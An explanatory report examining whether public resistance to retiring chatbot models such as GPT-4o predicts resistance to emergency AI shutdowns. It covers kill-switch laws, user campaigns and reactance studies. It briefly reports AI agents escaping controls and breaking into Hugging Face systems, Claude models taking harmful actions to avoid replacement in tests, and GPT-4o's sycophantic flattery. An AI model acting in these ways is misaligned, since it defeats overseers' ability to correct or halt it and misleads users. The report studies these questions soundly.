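# Whether resistance to retiring chatbot versions predicts resistance to emergency AI shutdown

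## What is the difference between retiring a chatbot version and shutting down a dangerous AI?

AI companies regularly replace older chatbot models with newer ones. In August 2025 OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT, withdrew its model GPT-4o when it released GPT-5. Users protested, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that paying customers could keep the old model, though the company prepared to withdraw it again in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Some people who worry about the dangers of AI reason that if users could make a company restore a chatbot, they may also obstruct the shutdown of an AI system that is doing serious harm. Others answer that nobody was treating GPT-4o as an emergency, and that people who are afraid of a system will not fight to keep it.

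A company trains a *model* by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called *weights*, until the program that uses them gives good answers. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers release models with *open weights*, which anyone can download. ChatGPT is a service, and OpenAI can replace the model behind it without changing the app or the subscription. A *model version* is one trained model that a company offers under a separate name, such as GPT-4o. *Retirement*, which companies also call deprecation, is the planned withdrawal of a version from a company's service, usually with a newer one available. An *emergency shutdown* means quickly halting an AI system because those in charge believe it is causing serious harm or is about to.

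*Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2024) calls "Can't we just switch it off?" a common reply to fears about AI. Whether the switch would work is a technical question, but somebody must also be willing to use it, and other people must be willing to let the decision stand. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, made a similar point about AI development as a whole in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca). Bourgon described an off switch as the technical, institutional and legal capability to impose restrictions, "should there be the political will".

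### Where the inference comes from

The worry is older than the GPT-4o protests. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was soon back in charge. Two days after the firing, Roko, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, argued in *Why can’t you just turn it off?* (2023) that people will not want to turn a dangerous AI off, because they care a great deal about money and little about small changes in the risk of catastrophe. In *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* (2023), Steve Newman described the firing as pressing a red button, which worked until pressure made the board "unpush" it.

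Readers of both essays raised objections that are also relevant to GPT-4o. One of Roko's commenters pointed out that the board had tried to turn off a company's leadership, not an AI. One of Newman's drew the opposite lesson from the essay, arguing that the board had support while people presumed Altman had done something bad and lost it when no such reason appeared, so switching off an AI would work if there was "an actual reason to do it". The 2023 episode is also weak evidence about users, because nobody was mourning a chatbot and the pressure came largely from employees and investors with money at stake.

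In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) analyzed 150 public posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, 74 in Japanese and 76 in English. Attachment to GPT-4o as a friend, partner or similar figure appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito concluded that attachment shortens the period in which providers and regulators can still change or remove a model, and makes later safety updates politically or commercially difficult.

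This is the most careful version of the inference, but the data support only its first part. Many of the people who posted about losing GPT-4o described it as a personal loss. But Naito found their posts by searching for reactions to the withdrawal, mostly on X, so they cannot show how common the feeling was among all users. No one in the sample was responding to an announcement that GPT-4o was dangerous. It is reasonable to infer trouble for regulators from grief over a product, but the posts do not test that inference.

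### Two kinds of switching off

Companies retire chatbot versions mostly for routine business reasons. When OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, it said that newer versions now had the warmth and creative help users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been more open about cost. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it wrote that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number. It also promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so that it could bring one back.

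The record on emergency shutdown consists largely of plans and draft laws. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes the procedure OpenAI adopted after AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their intended controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An automated monitor alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

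Governments want their own powers to intervene. In the US Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu's office published in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security issue emergency orders. A rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require the government to state the basis for each order and lift it once the risk has passed, according to a summary from Representative Lori Trahan's office (2026). The European Union already has a milder power under *Article 93* of its AI Act, which lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

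| | Retiring a chatbot version | Emergency shutdown of a dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reason given | Better successors, few remaining users, the cost of serving many models | Serious harm, under way or about to happen |
| Urgency | Low. GPT-4o's users had 15 days' notice in 2026, though no warning in August 2025 | High. Axios reports a limit of 30 minutes at OpenAI |
| Substitute offered | Usually a newer version | Perhaps none. The *AI Kill Switch Act* mentions a backup system or an earlier version |
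| Who decides | The company | The company's staff, or a government |
| Legal force | None: the company may change its mind | None if the company acts alone; penalties for defiance if a government has the power to give orders |
| How many services stop | Often one. GPT-4o left ChatGPT but stayed available to programmers | Possibly all. For GPT-4 in 2023, Newman counted ChatGPT, several programmers' interfaces and Microsoft's separate copies |
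| Can the act be undone? | Yes, while the company keeps the weights | Technically yes, if the weights survive; under an order, only once the government or a court lifts it |
| Do people agree there is danger? | The question need not come up | Unknown beforehand, and perhaps disputed throughout |

Under the American bill, a company that ignored an emergency order could pay up to $20 million a day, according to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident*. That penalty would give the company a reason to resist pressure from angry subscribers, whereas in August 2025 they were objecting to a product decision that Altman was free to reverse. The draft would also require companies to preserve the weights, so the model would remain intact after a shutdown and users could campaign for its return.

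A dangerous AI may not be one that users are attached to. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were running in an internal evaluation, according to TechRepublic, and OpenAI could have paused them without affecting any user's chatbot. Resistance to retiring GPT-4o can predict resistance to an emergency shutdown only if the dangerous system is also the companion, or runs on the same model, so that halting one means losing the other.

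The bottom row of the table is probably the most important. Roko anticipated the objection that people will want to switch AI off once the danger is clear. Roko replied that people may not take the threat seriously early on, and by the time they do, the system may be too powerful to stop. If that is right, the shutdowns that matter will come while the danger is still in dispute, and many users could see them as much like retiring a chatbot version for an unconvincing reason.

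Casey Newton distinguished the two cases in *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, a Platformer newsletter column from August 2025. Newton advised AI companies not to shut off access to their models without warning, but added in brackets, "Except in case of risk of catastrophic harm." Otherwise, Newton wrote, people deserved at least several months to move from one model to another, and companies should look for ways to keep old models online even longer. The exception is a single sentence, and Newton did not discuss who would judge the risk or how much evidence they would need. The advice is also about what companies owe their customers, and a user might accept it entirely but deny that the exception applies to the model they are losing.

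Some real cases fall between the two categories. In spring 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter its users to a worrying degree, and OpenAI replaced it with an earlier version a few days later, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI withdrew the update quickly because of a fault, but a substitute was ready and no catastrophe was in sight. The final retirement of GPT-4o is harder to classify. OpenAI's announcement did not call the model dangerous, but TechRadar's *I’m losing one of the most important people in my life* observed that the warmth and affirmation people valued in it also appear to have made it risky.

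National rules in China led companies to withdraw *companion chatbots*, which act as a friend, partner or character. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) found that users there disputed the official view that their attachment was unhealthy dependency. They called the restrictions disproportionate and proposed other forms of regulation instead. Cases like these are more informative than the GPT-4o reversal alone, because users had to decide whether to believe a claim of harm.

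### What "resistance" and "predict" can mean

In this report, "resistance" refers to what people do, although writers on AI safety often use "shutdown resistance" for a model's own attempts to keep running. The word covers several kinds of behavior that can occur separately.

A person may grieve for a retired chatbot while accepting that the decision to retire it was right, so evidence of grief is not enough to show protest. Platformer describes a mock funeral in San Francisco in August 2025, where some 200 people mourned Anthropic's retired Claude 3 models and listened to eulogies. Protest goes further because it asks somebody to act. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 social media posts from #Keep4o, the campaign to keep or restore GPT-4o. The protest in August 2025 changed the outcome, but users also fought the retirement of February 2026,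 and GPT-4o still left ChatGPT on the scheduled day. The loudness of a protest therefore tells us little about whether it will succeed.

"Predict" is ambiguous in a similar way. It may mean only that some people will object if somebody shuts down a widely used AI in an emergency. This is close to certain, even without the example of GPT-4o. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to Platformer. Almost any decision affecting that many people will have opponents, and even a tenth of a percent of them would be 700,000 people. People worry about the stronger claim that the objectors will delay the shutdown, prevent it or get it reversed.

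Public resistance could delay, reverse or prevent an emergency shutdown, each in a different way. OpenAI released GPT-5 on a Thursday, and Altman promised the return of GPT-4o that Sunday. Three days is fast for a consumer campaign, but a team with a 30-minute limit would have finished the shutdown long before the campaign began, so protests could hardly delay it. Users might still get the shutdown reversed afterwards, which is what Newman meant by unpushing the button. They might also prevent it without protesting, if the person in charge foresees the outcry and decides to wait for better evidence. Newman considered this a serious danger because pressing the button is "a fast route to unpopularity" and there is always a case for waiting a little longer. The GPT-4o reversal is direct evidence about getting a decision undone. It is at best suggestive evidence about deterrence, because OpenAI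 did go ahead with the retirement in August 2025 and again six months later.

Whether the stronger claim holds depends on what caused the resistance. Behaviour carries over to a new situation only if its causes are also present there and nothing new is strong enough to cancel their effect. Lai traces the GPT-4o protests to two investments. The first is *relational attachment*, a user's bond with the chatbot as a friend, partner or source of comfort. The second is *instrumental dependence*, reliance on the model for work or daily tasks, which makes losing it disruptive whatever the user feels about it. Lai also found that taking away users' choice turned private grievance into collective protest, and Naito likewise blames the short notice and the compulsory switch.

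Some of the evidence from retirements also applies to an emergency shutdown, which would come with less notice than GPT-4o's users had in 2026, no choice and possibly no substitute. On Lai's and Naito's accounts, those conditions should make people angrier. Fear of the system and a legal order would reduce resistance, and neither was present in August 2025. But fear would only help if people believed the warning, and the users most attached to the system may be the least likely to believe it.

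## What have campaigns against retirement achieved?

Users have twice persuaded OpenAI to reverse a retirement. In August 2025 it restored GPT-4o for paying customers, and in September it agreed to keep an old voice mode. OpenAI has since resisted pressure to keep GPT-4o, and it has scheduled both GPT-5.6 and that voice mode to end in December 2026.

| Date | What OpenAI withdrew or restricted | Notice | Result |
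|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | A flattering update to GPT-4o | None | Gone within days; the earlier version returned |
| August 2025 | GPT-4o and seven other models | None | GPT-4o back for paying users within five days |
| September 2025 | Standard voice mode | Some weeks | OpenAI dropped the plan |
| Late September 2025 | GPT-4o's replies in emotional or sensitive conversations | None | OpenAI kept the restriction |
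| February 2026 | GPT-4o, again | 15 days | Retired on schedule |
| December 2026 | Standard and Advanced voice modes | 31 days | Due to end on 11 December |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 | About a month | Due to end on 23 December |

### The reversals of 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reports that ChatGPT users lost the older models as soon as their accounts received GPT-5, and that their old conversations then opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. GPT-4o had been the default for most users, so the change affected many people who had never chosen a model. Programmers could still use the older models through the API, the interface that lets other software use a model.

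About a day later, around noon in California on 8 August, Altman promised in a reply to Reddit users to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. Willison copied the reply into a post six minutes after it appeared, though some accounts date the promise to the following Sunday. By 12 August all paying users had the model again, and Altman said OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" before any later retirement.

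This was a limited concession that postponed GPT-4o's retirement. Free users did not get the model back, and Altman said OpenAI would watch how many people used it before deciding how long to support it. GPT-4.5, another withdrawn model, returned only for the most expensive personal plan because it needed so many chips to run.

The second, less well-known reversal concerned Standard voice, the older way of talking to ChatGPT aloud, which OpenAI had planned to switch off on 9 September 2025. After many complaints, OpenAI abandoned the plan on 10 September, according to InternetUA's *Мінус два режими* (2026). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the mode was special to many people and that the company wanted to get the transition right. Users had known about this retirement for weeks, so a company can back down even without the shock of a sudden removal.

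Later that month, users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that another model answered when they raised emotional or sensitive subjects, and they started a petition against the switching. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports that Turley said the switching was a safety measure and that OpenAI continued it. Of the 2025 disputes, this one most resembles users resisting a safety intervention, but OpenAI could hold its position more easily because the same users still had GPT-4o for everything else.

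### Why the campaign failed in February 2026

GPT-4o's supporters kept campaigning after August. In a livestreamed question session in late October 2025, they asked so many questions about the model that there was little time for other subjects. Altman told them that the model was harming some users, but promised that paying adults would keep it, at least for the time being. Three months later, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model.

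OpenAI's stated reasons for retiring the model were low usage and better successors. It said it had restored the model in August because some subscribers needed more time to move their work, especially creative work, and preferred its conversational style. It said it had since used their feedback in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a "Friendly" style and adjust the warmth of replies.

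The fullest account of OpenAI's internal reasons for retiring GPT-4o is a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report, republished by To Vima. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials wanted to scrap the model partly because they had found its potential for harm difficult to contain, and preferred to push users towards safer models. A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed another person. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, had compiled 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions and said that most involved GPT-4o.

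The plaintiffs' lawyers say their lawsuits forced OpenAI to act. They have an interest in saying so, and the Journal's unnamed sources did not say how much the lawsuits mattered compared with cost or low usage. The timing fits the lawyers' claim. The first families sued in August 2025, the month OpenAI restored GPT-4o, and seven more suits followed in November, according to QbitAI, so keeping the model had become legally riskier by the time OpenAI tried again to retire it.

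The campaigners repeated every method they had used in August and added some new ones. They posted screenshots of cancelled subscriptions and gathered more than 20,000 signatures on a Change.org petition. When Altman appeared on a podcast a week before the retirement date, a host remarked that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. The Journal's sources said that OpenAI staff had workshopped how to announce the retirement respectfully because they expected some users to be upset.

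GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February, with no extension for the individual users who had protested. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could use it until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task.

Several things had changed since August, and two attempts to retire one model are too few to separate their effects. Advance notice probably mattered least, since users had notice about Standard voice and their campaign still succeeded. Better substitutes may have reduced the number of objectors, but the remaining ones were not satisfied and told Fortune that GPT-5.2 was not on their wavelength. The fall in usage looks more important, because Altman had said in August that usage would decide the matter, and by January OpenAI could cite a share of 0.1%.

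OpenAI had helped lower that share. After August, free users could not choose GPT-4o, and subscribers had to select it from a submenu for each new chat. A petition of 2 February 2026 objected to the 0.1% figure on these grounds, adding that ChatGPT had been automatically switching people to GPT-5 for months. The objection is partly fair. If one user in twenty had a paid plan, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose the model. That is still a small minority, but the figure measures how many people would take extra steps to reach GPT-4o, and is weak evidence of how many would have kept it as a default.

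The February 2026 retirement is limited evidence about emergencies because OpenAI gave in first, then spent six months moving people elsewhere, and retired the model once few of them were left. Nobody would have six months in an emergency. An emergency shutdown of a popular model would combine the safety motive of February 2026 with the conditions of August 2025, when the retired model was still the one most people used.

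Altman's remark in October was the closest OpenAI came to a public warning about GPT-4o, but it was hardly an official one, since he made it in a question session and it was followed by a promise to keep the model available. The campaign continued afterwards, and some users dismissed the talk of mental harm as a moral panic.

### How many people were protesting?

OpenAI published a percentage but no head count, so the size of the group depends on assumptions about ChatGPT's user base. Quiroz-Gutierrez used an estimate of 100 million daily users and calculated that 0.1% is about 100,000 people. Futurism used a reported 800 million weekly users and estimated hundreds of thousands. Futurism's method could give at most 800,000, and only if every weekly user opened ChatGPT every day.

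| Group | Size | Per million of 800 million weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| People choosing GPT-4o on a given day, January 2026 | 100,000 to 800,000 | 125 to 1,000 |
| Signatures on the main petition, October 2026 | 23,930 | 30 |
| Accounts behind the #Keep4o posts that Lai analysed | 1,482 at most | Under 2 |
| Signatures on the February petition to release the weights | 472 | 0.6 |
| People at a vigil outside OpenAI, 28 February 2026 | A little over 30 | 0.04 |

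These comparisons are rough because people can sign a petition without using GPT-4o, and Lai studied only a selection of posts, so the whole campaign certainly involved more accounts. The Journal counted more than 20,000 signers across more than half a dozen petitions, whereas QbitAI reports that many for a single petition in the same period. Either way, signers were a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users but a noticeable fraction of GPT-4o's. The main petition's total equals 24% of GPT-4o's daily users by the lower estimate of their number and 3% by the higher one.

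The group has persisted but has recruited slowly. The main petition dates from April 2025, four months before OpenAI first removed the model. It passed 20,000 signatures around the time of the final retirement and gained fewer than 4,000 more over the next eight months. ChatGPT meanwhile kept growing, and by August 2026 it had a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT の GPT‑5.6 Sol を改善し、無料ユーザーの利用機会を拡大* (2026).

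A group this small could not keep a product on sale once the company had decided to end it. That should not be very reassuring, because some forms of resistance need few people. While the petitions were circulating, some users were trying to build their own version of GPT-4o through the API, using the original to train it. If even one had succeeded, that would have done more to keep something like GPT-4o running than thousands of signatures did.

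### The rollback of April 2025

Users had not resisted when OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. They took about 24 hours to do this because rushing might have caused new faults.

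Users had, in a sense, asked for this behaviour through their ratings. OpenAI had begun training the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. The company thought that this new signal had weakened another one that had been keeping flattery in check. In a trial before the release, the few users who tried the update appeared to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision.

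Neither OpenAI nor the Journal describes any campaign to keep the update. People on X and Reddit prompted the model to give absurd compliments for fun. Users had only a few days to grow attached to the update, and its replacement was the GPT-4o they already knew. Anyone could also see the fault for themselves within a minute. When users lose this little, a company can evidently withdraw a model quickly for safety reasons without a revolt.

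The rollback was therefore an easy test, and it left much of the problem in place. According to the Journal, the restored version was still sycophantic. OpenAI removed the exaggerated sycophancy in four days but took until the following February to remove the model that had the ordinary form.

### Retirements since GPT-4o

OpenAI now retires models so often that protesters have little time to organize before the next retirement. It removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026. On 28 May it announced in its *Model Release Notes* that it was retiring o3 and GPT-4.5, which it described as older models with limited usage. OpenAI had brought both back after the protests of August 2025, so that gain did not last either.

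In early October OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5, released in April, would leave every ChatGPT plan, including the business version and the programming tool Codex, on 14 October. *永别了，GPT-5.5* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, described an immediate flood of comments under the announcement. It complained that the newer models use more computation per answer and would cost people more, which is a practical objection rather than grief for a lost friend. OpenAI told GPT-5.5's users to move to GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, and those who chose GPT-5.6 Sol soon learned that they would have to move again ten weeks later.

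OpenAI plans to retire GPT-5.6 on 23 December, with GPT-6.2 Sol as the new default, and users have protested on X about losing their favourite model (Qué!, *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto*, 2026). Some call the change painful and the replacement inferior (Blake, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, 2026). Such complaints are now common when a new model is released, and they are not evidence that the objectors will get their way.

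The dispute over voice is a better test, because OpenAI is again attempting a retirement that users once stopped. On 10 November 2026 it announced that GPT-Live, a model it had released in July, would replace Standard and Advanced voice on 11 December. OpenAI says nearly everyone who talks to ChatGPT already uses GPT-Live, according to *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month* (McNeal, 2026). Advanced voice will remain available for live video and screen sharing until GPT-Live supports them. The retirement of GPT-4o followed much the same sequence. OpenAI reversed its first attempt, most people moved to something newer, and OpenAI then tried again, citing low usage.

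TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* described the opponents as few but very vocal. One of them, a business owner who founded a Reddit community of just over 1,100 members, wrote the petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026). In it, the founder instructs supporters to talk about work, accessibility and the pace of conversation, and not to base their appeals on ChatGPT being a romantic partner or only companion, or on threats of self-harm. The founder reasons that, because OpenAI has spoken publicly about unhealthy emotional reliance, these arguments would turn a product discussion into one about safety.

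The founder apparently expects a campaign based on attachment to lose once safety comes up, and says the community supports appropriate safety protections. This is some evidence that organised users would accept a safety reason in principle. But if campaigners advise one another to hide attachment, their public statements in future protests will make practical reasons look more common than they are.

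### From restoring GPT-4o to releasing its weights

The #Keep4o campaign is still going, but its demands have changed. In August 2025 supporters wanted GPT-4o back in ChatGPT. In the petition of 2 February 2026, which has 472 signatures, they asked OpenAI to release the weights and the model's design under a licence for non-commercial research. At the end of July a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights organisation, demanded the weights of the March 2025 version under Apache 2.0, a licence that also permits commercial use. Failing that, it wanted a public promise that OpenAI would not delete them.

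The coalition argued that OpenAI itself had rated GPT-4o as low risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous behaviour in an August 2024 safety report. In making this argument, the coalition accepted that a dangerous model should remain unavailable and denied that GPT-4o was dangerous. But the lawsuits allege harm from ordinary conversation, which the three ratings do not cover.

On 7 October a long-standing supporter who posts as BlueBeba published another proposal, asking OpenAI to adopt an archive policy and release models it no longer develops. This is a much larger request than letting users select an old model again, because releasing the weights would end OpenAI's control over whether anyone runs the model. OpenAI had not replied to the campaign's demands by 11 October, according to QbitAI. It was also due to end API access to the earliest version of GPT-4o on 23 October,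 though later versions would remain.

### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic had already committed to preserving the weights of its own models, which was the minimum that the coalition wanted from OpenAI. The commitment, made in November 2025, also covers models that Anthropic uses heavily inside the company from then on. Anthropic keeps the files to itself, so only it can bring a model back.

Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and to record any preferences it expresses about future models, though the company does not promise to act on them. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the model's answers were mostly neutral about being retired, but they included a request for more support for users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then published a support page for people switching between models.

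Concern for such users was one of Anthropic's reasons. It also wanted to keep old models available for research, and it thought models might have interests of their own that retirement could harm, though it considered this speculative. Its remaining reason was safety. Some Claude models had taken harmful actions to avoid replacement in tests with invented scenarios, when they had no other way to object, and Anthropic hoped gentler retirement would give models less reason to do this.

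Anthropic said at the time that it was considering keeping a few models available after retirement, and it has since done so at least once. Paying users could still use Claude Opus 3 after it retired in January 2026, and a few weeks later Anthropic gave the model a blog, QbitAI reports. OpenAI similarly agreed in August 2025 to let paying users continue using GPT-4o, but it did so under pressure and ended their access six months later.

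## Why did users object, and would those reasons hold in an emergency?

GPT-4o's supporters objected because they had lost a companion, a working tool or a choice, because they thought the replacement was worse, and because they did not trust OpenAI. An emergency shutdown would weaken some of these objections if users believed the danger was real, since the danger would justify the loss in a way that the retirement never did. But it would strengthen others, because users would have no notice, no choice and perhaps no replacement.

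### What supporters wrote

Three researchers have counted the reasons people gave in public posts. Naito and Lai looked at the first days of the protest in August 2025. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed it until the end of March 2026, several weeks after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

| | Naito | Lai | Wu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 150 | 1,482 | 61,846 |
| Accounts | Not reported | 381 | 6,270 |
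| Period | 8–9 August 2025 | 6–14 August 2025 | August 2025 to March 2026 |
| Languages | Japanese and English | English | 38 |
| Search | Terms such as "gpt4o", mostly on X | #keep4o on X | #keep4o on X, without replies |
| Who classified the posts | Naito and a language model | Two researchers, with word lists for one test | A language model |
| Posts expressing attachment | 78% of Japanese, 38% of English | 27% | 37% of posts that gave a reason |

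The figures for attachment differ partly because the researchers counted differently. Naito put each post in one category, choosing the more emotional one when a post was ambiguous. Lai allowed a post several categories, and 59% of the posts fitted none of them. Wu found attachment in 37% of the posts that stated a reason, but in only 15% of all the posts clear enough to classify. Attachment was a leading reason for wanting GPT-4o back, but most of the English posts that Naito and Lai collected did not express it.

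In 13% of the posts Lai analyzed, users said they relied on GPT-4o for work or other tasks, and 6% expressed both reliance and attachment. The two can be hard to separate. One person called the model "my partner in my creative business" and said its removal without notice was a huge blow to that business.

Lai also asked how private losses became a public campaign. Lai used lists of words and phrases to identify posts that mentioned losing a choice and posts that demanded rights, consent or a say in OpenAI's decisions. Such demands appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned lost choice and in 14.9% of the others. They appeared in 51.6% of the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced" or "imposed". Language of grief and betrayal was only slightly more common in posts about lost choice, and that difference could have been due to chance.

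The 51.6% is only 16 posts, and Lai calls the result suggestive. Both measures also come from the wording of the same post, and someone who writes that a company "forced" a change on them is already close to complaining about rights. The two complaints clearly go together, but people might also have protested a gentler removal, since users of Standard voice objected in 2025 despite having weeks of notice.

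Wu separated more reasons than the other two. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. A post could count under two categories of reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| GPT-4o's way of talking and the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
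| No equivalent substitute | 28% |
| Wider social values, such as equal access | 25% |
| Personal help and a shared working history | 11% |

GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, did most of the classification, and the results are rough. When a person reclassified 200 posts, agreement with the majority label from five language models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 for these six reasons, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Differences of a few percentage points therefore mean little. Posts that cited rights were the most likely to give no other reason; 34% gave none, compared with 11% of posts that praised GPT-4o's way of talking.

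All three samples are self-selected. A search for #keep4o finds people who want to keep GPT-4o, and misses those who switched without complaint or were glad to see it go. The percentages are of posts, not people. Accounts averaged almost ten posts each in Wu's sample and almost four in Lai's, so a few prolific campaigners can shift the percentages. These two samples are also not independent, because Lai and Wu searched X for the same hashtag over overlapping dates. All three samples are useful for comparing objectors' reasons, but they cannot show what proportion of users objected in 2025 or would object to an emergency shutdown.

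### Why a good reason may not calm people

Lai attributes the link between coercion and protest to *reactance*, the urge to resist and regain a freedom that a person feels someone has taken away by force. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966. People in this state become angry, argue against the restriction and often want the forbidden thing more. Brehm thought that even a well-justified restriction could provoke reactance, so an official warning may not be enough to prevent resistance.

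Sittenthaler, Steindl and Jonas (2015), in *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions*, tested this idea on 57 students in Salzburg. The students imagined phoning a landlord who refused to let a flat to a student. In one version the landlord hung up; in another he apologised and explained that earlier student tenants had caused problems. On a five-point scale, reactance averaged 3.84 without the explanation and 3.78 with it, compared with 2.19 among students who imagined getting the flat. The explanation delayed the rise in the students' heart rates, but they reported about as much anger with it as without it.

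However, the landlord's explanation was poor. The landlord held the caller responsible for what other students had done, and nobody was in danger. With about 19 students in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference. It gives reason to doubt that just any explanation would be enough, but it is weak evidence about whether a convincing one would be.

Whether people think they can still avoid the restriction may matter more. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, told 76 undergraduates that experts had concluded that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. Some students also read that the new limits would definitely come into force, and others that officials still had to vote on them but would probably approve. Students who read that the limits were definite viewed them more favourably than students who read only the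 experts' conclusion. Those who read that a vote remained viewed them less favourably, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both effects came from students who drove often.

A second experiment, with 258 people in the United States, concerned a ban on using a phone while driving. People who thought the ban was certain played down the importance of phoning at the wheel. When there was even a small chance that officials would reject the ban, people thought phoning at the wheel was more important than did people who hadn't read about a ban. Everyone in these experiments had read about a risk to safety, so giving a safety reason was not enough to prevent reactance.

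If this carries over to chatbots, OpenAI's quick reversal in August 2025 made later removals harder to accept, because users had learned that protest could work. A government order that nobody expected to change might meet less resistance than a company's decision. But an emergency shutdown would often be temporary, and Laurin and colleagues count a restriction as absolute only if it is complete, certain and permanent. The FRONTIER Act would require the government to lift an order once the risk had passed, which is a sensible limit on official power but would also give users a reason to keep hoping and campaigning.

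The experiments varied how certain a restriction was, but not how long it would last. Laurin and colleagues also warn that people may not come to accept a restriction that is too sudden or too abhorrent, even if it is certain. An emergency shutdown would be sudden, and some users would find the loss of a companion abhorrent.

### Leaving, protesting or mourning

People who dislike what a company has done can leave or stay and complain, responses the economist Albert Hirschman called *exit* and *voice*. Protest becomes more likely when leaving is hard and the company offers few ways to be heard. Lai argues that many of GPT-4o's supporters saw no way to leave, because they thought their companion could exist only in that model. One user wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." In that user's view, no rival company could supply Rui, so the user could only press OpenAI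 to bring GPT-4o back.

Wu's figures seem to support Lai's account, since only 2.3% of the classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. However, anyone who had happily moved to another chatbot had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o. Other users looked for a workaround, including the ones who tried to build their own GPT-4o through the API. Lai's account fits the people who stayed to campaign better than GPT-4o's users in general.

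The end of Soulmate, an app for creating AI companions, shows what attached users do when they can't get a decision reversed. Al-Sibai reports in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down* that users learned in September 2023 that they had only a week left with their companions. Jaime Banks, who studies relationships between people and machines, saw them discussing the closure online, obtained ethics approval within about a day and asked them to describe what was happening. Her paper, *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), drew on responses from 60 people, according to Syracuse University, where she works.

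Users had time to say goodbye. Many grieved deeply, though a few were merely disappointed. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* quotes a man who said he felt he was losing the love of his life. Banks found that users knew the companion was not a real person but still considered their feelings about it real. Many comforted one another in online forums.

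According to Lai's summary of the paper, users who thought the companion was portable tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it belonged to the app mourned it as a death. None of these accounts describes a campaign like #Keep4o. Strong attachment alone does not seem to produce organised resistance, and people may also need somebody who can give them what they want.

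Soulmate's closure is an imperfect guide to how users would react to an emergency shutdown. Soulmate had thousands of users, far fewer than ChatGPT's hundreds of millions, and the whole service was closing. OpenAI would still be in business after an emergency shutdown, probably with the weights on its servers, so users would have an obvious target for their objections. Banks's participants had also responded to a forum post, which probably attracted the people most affected by the closure.

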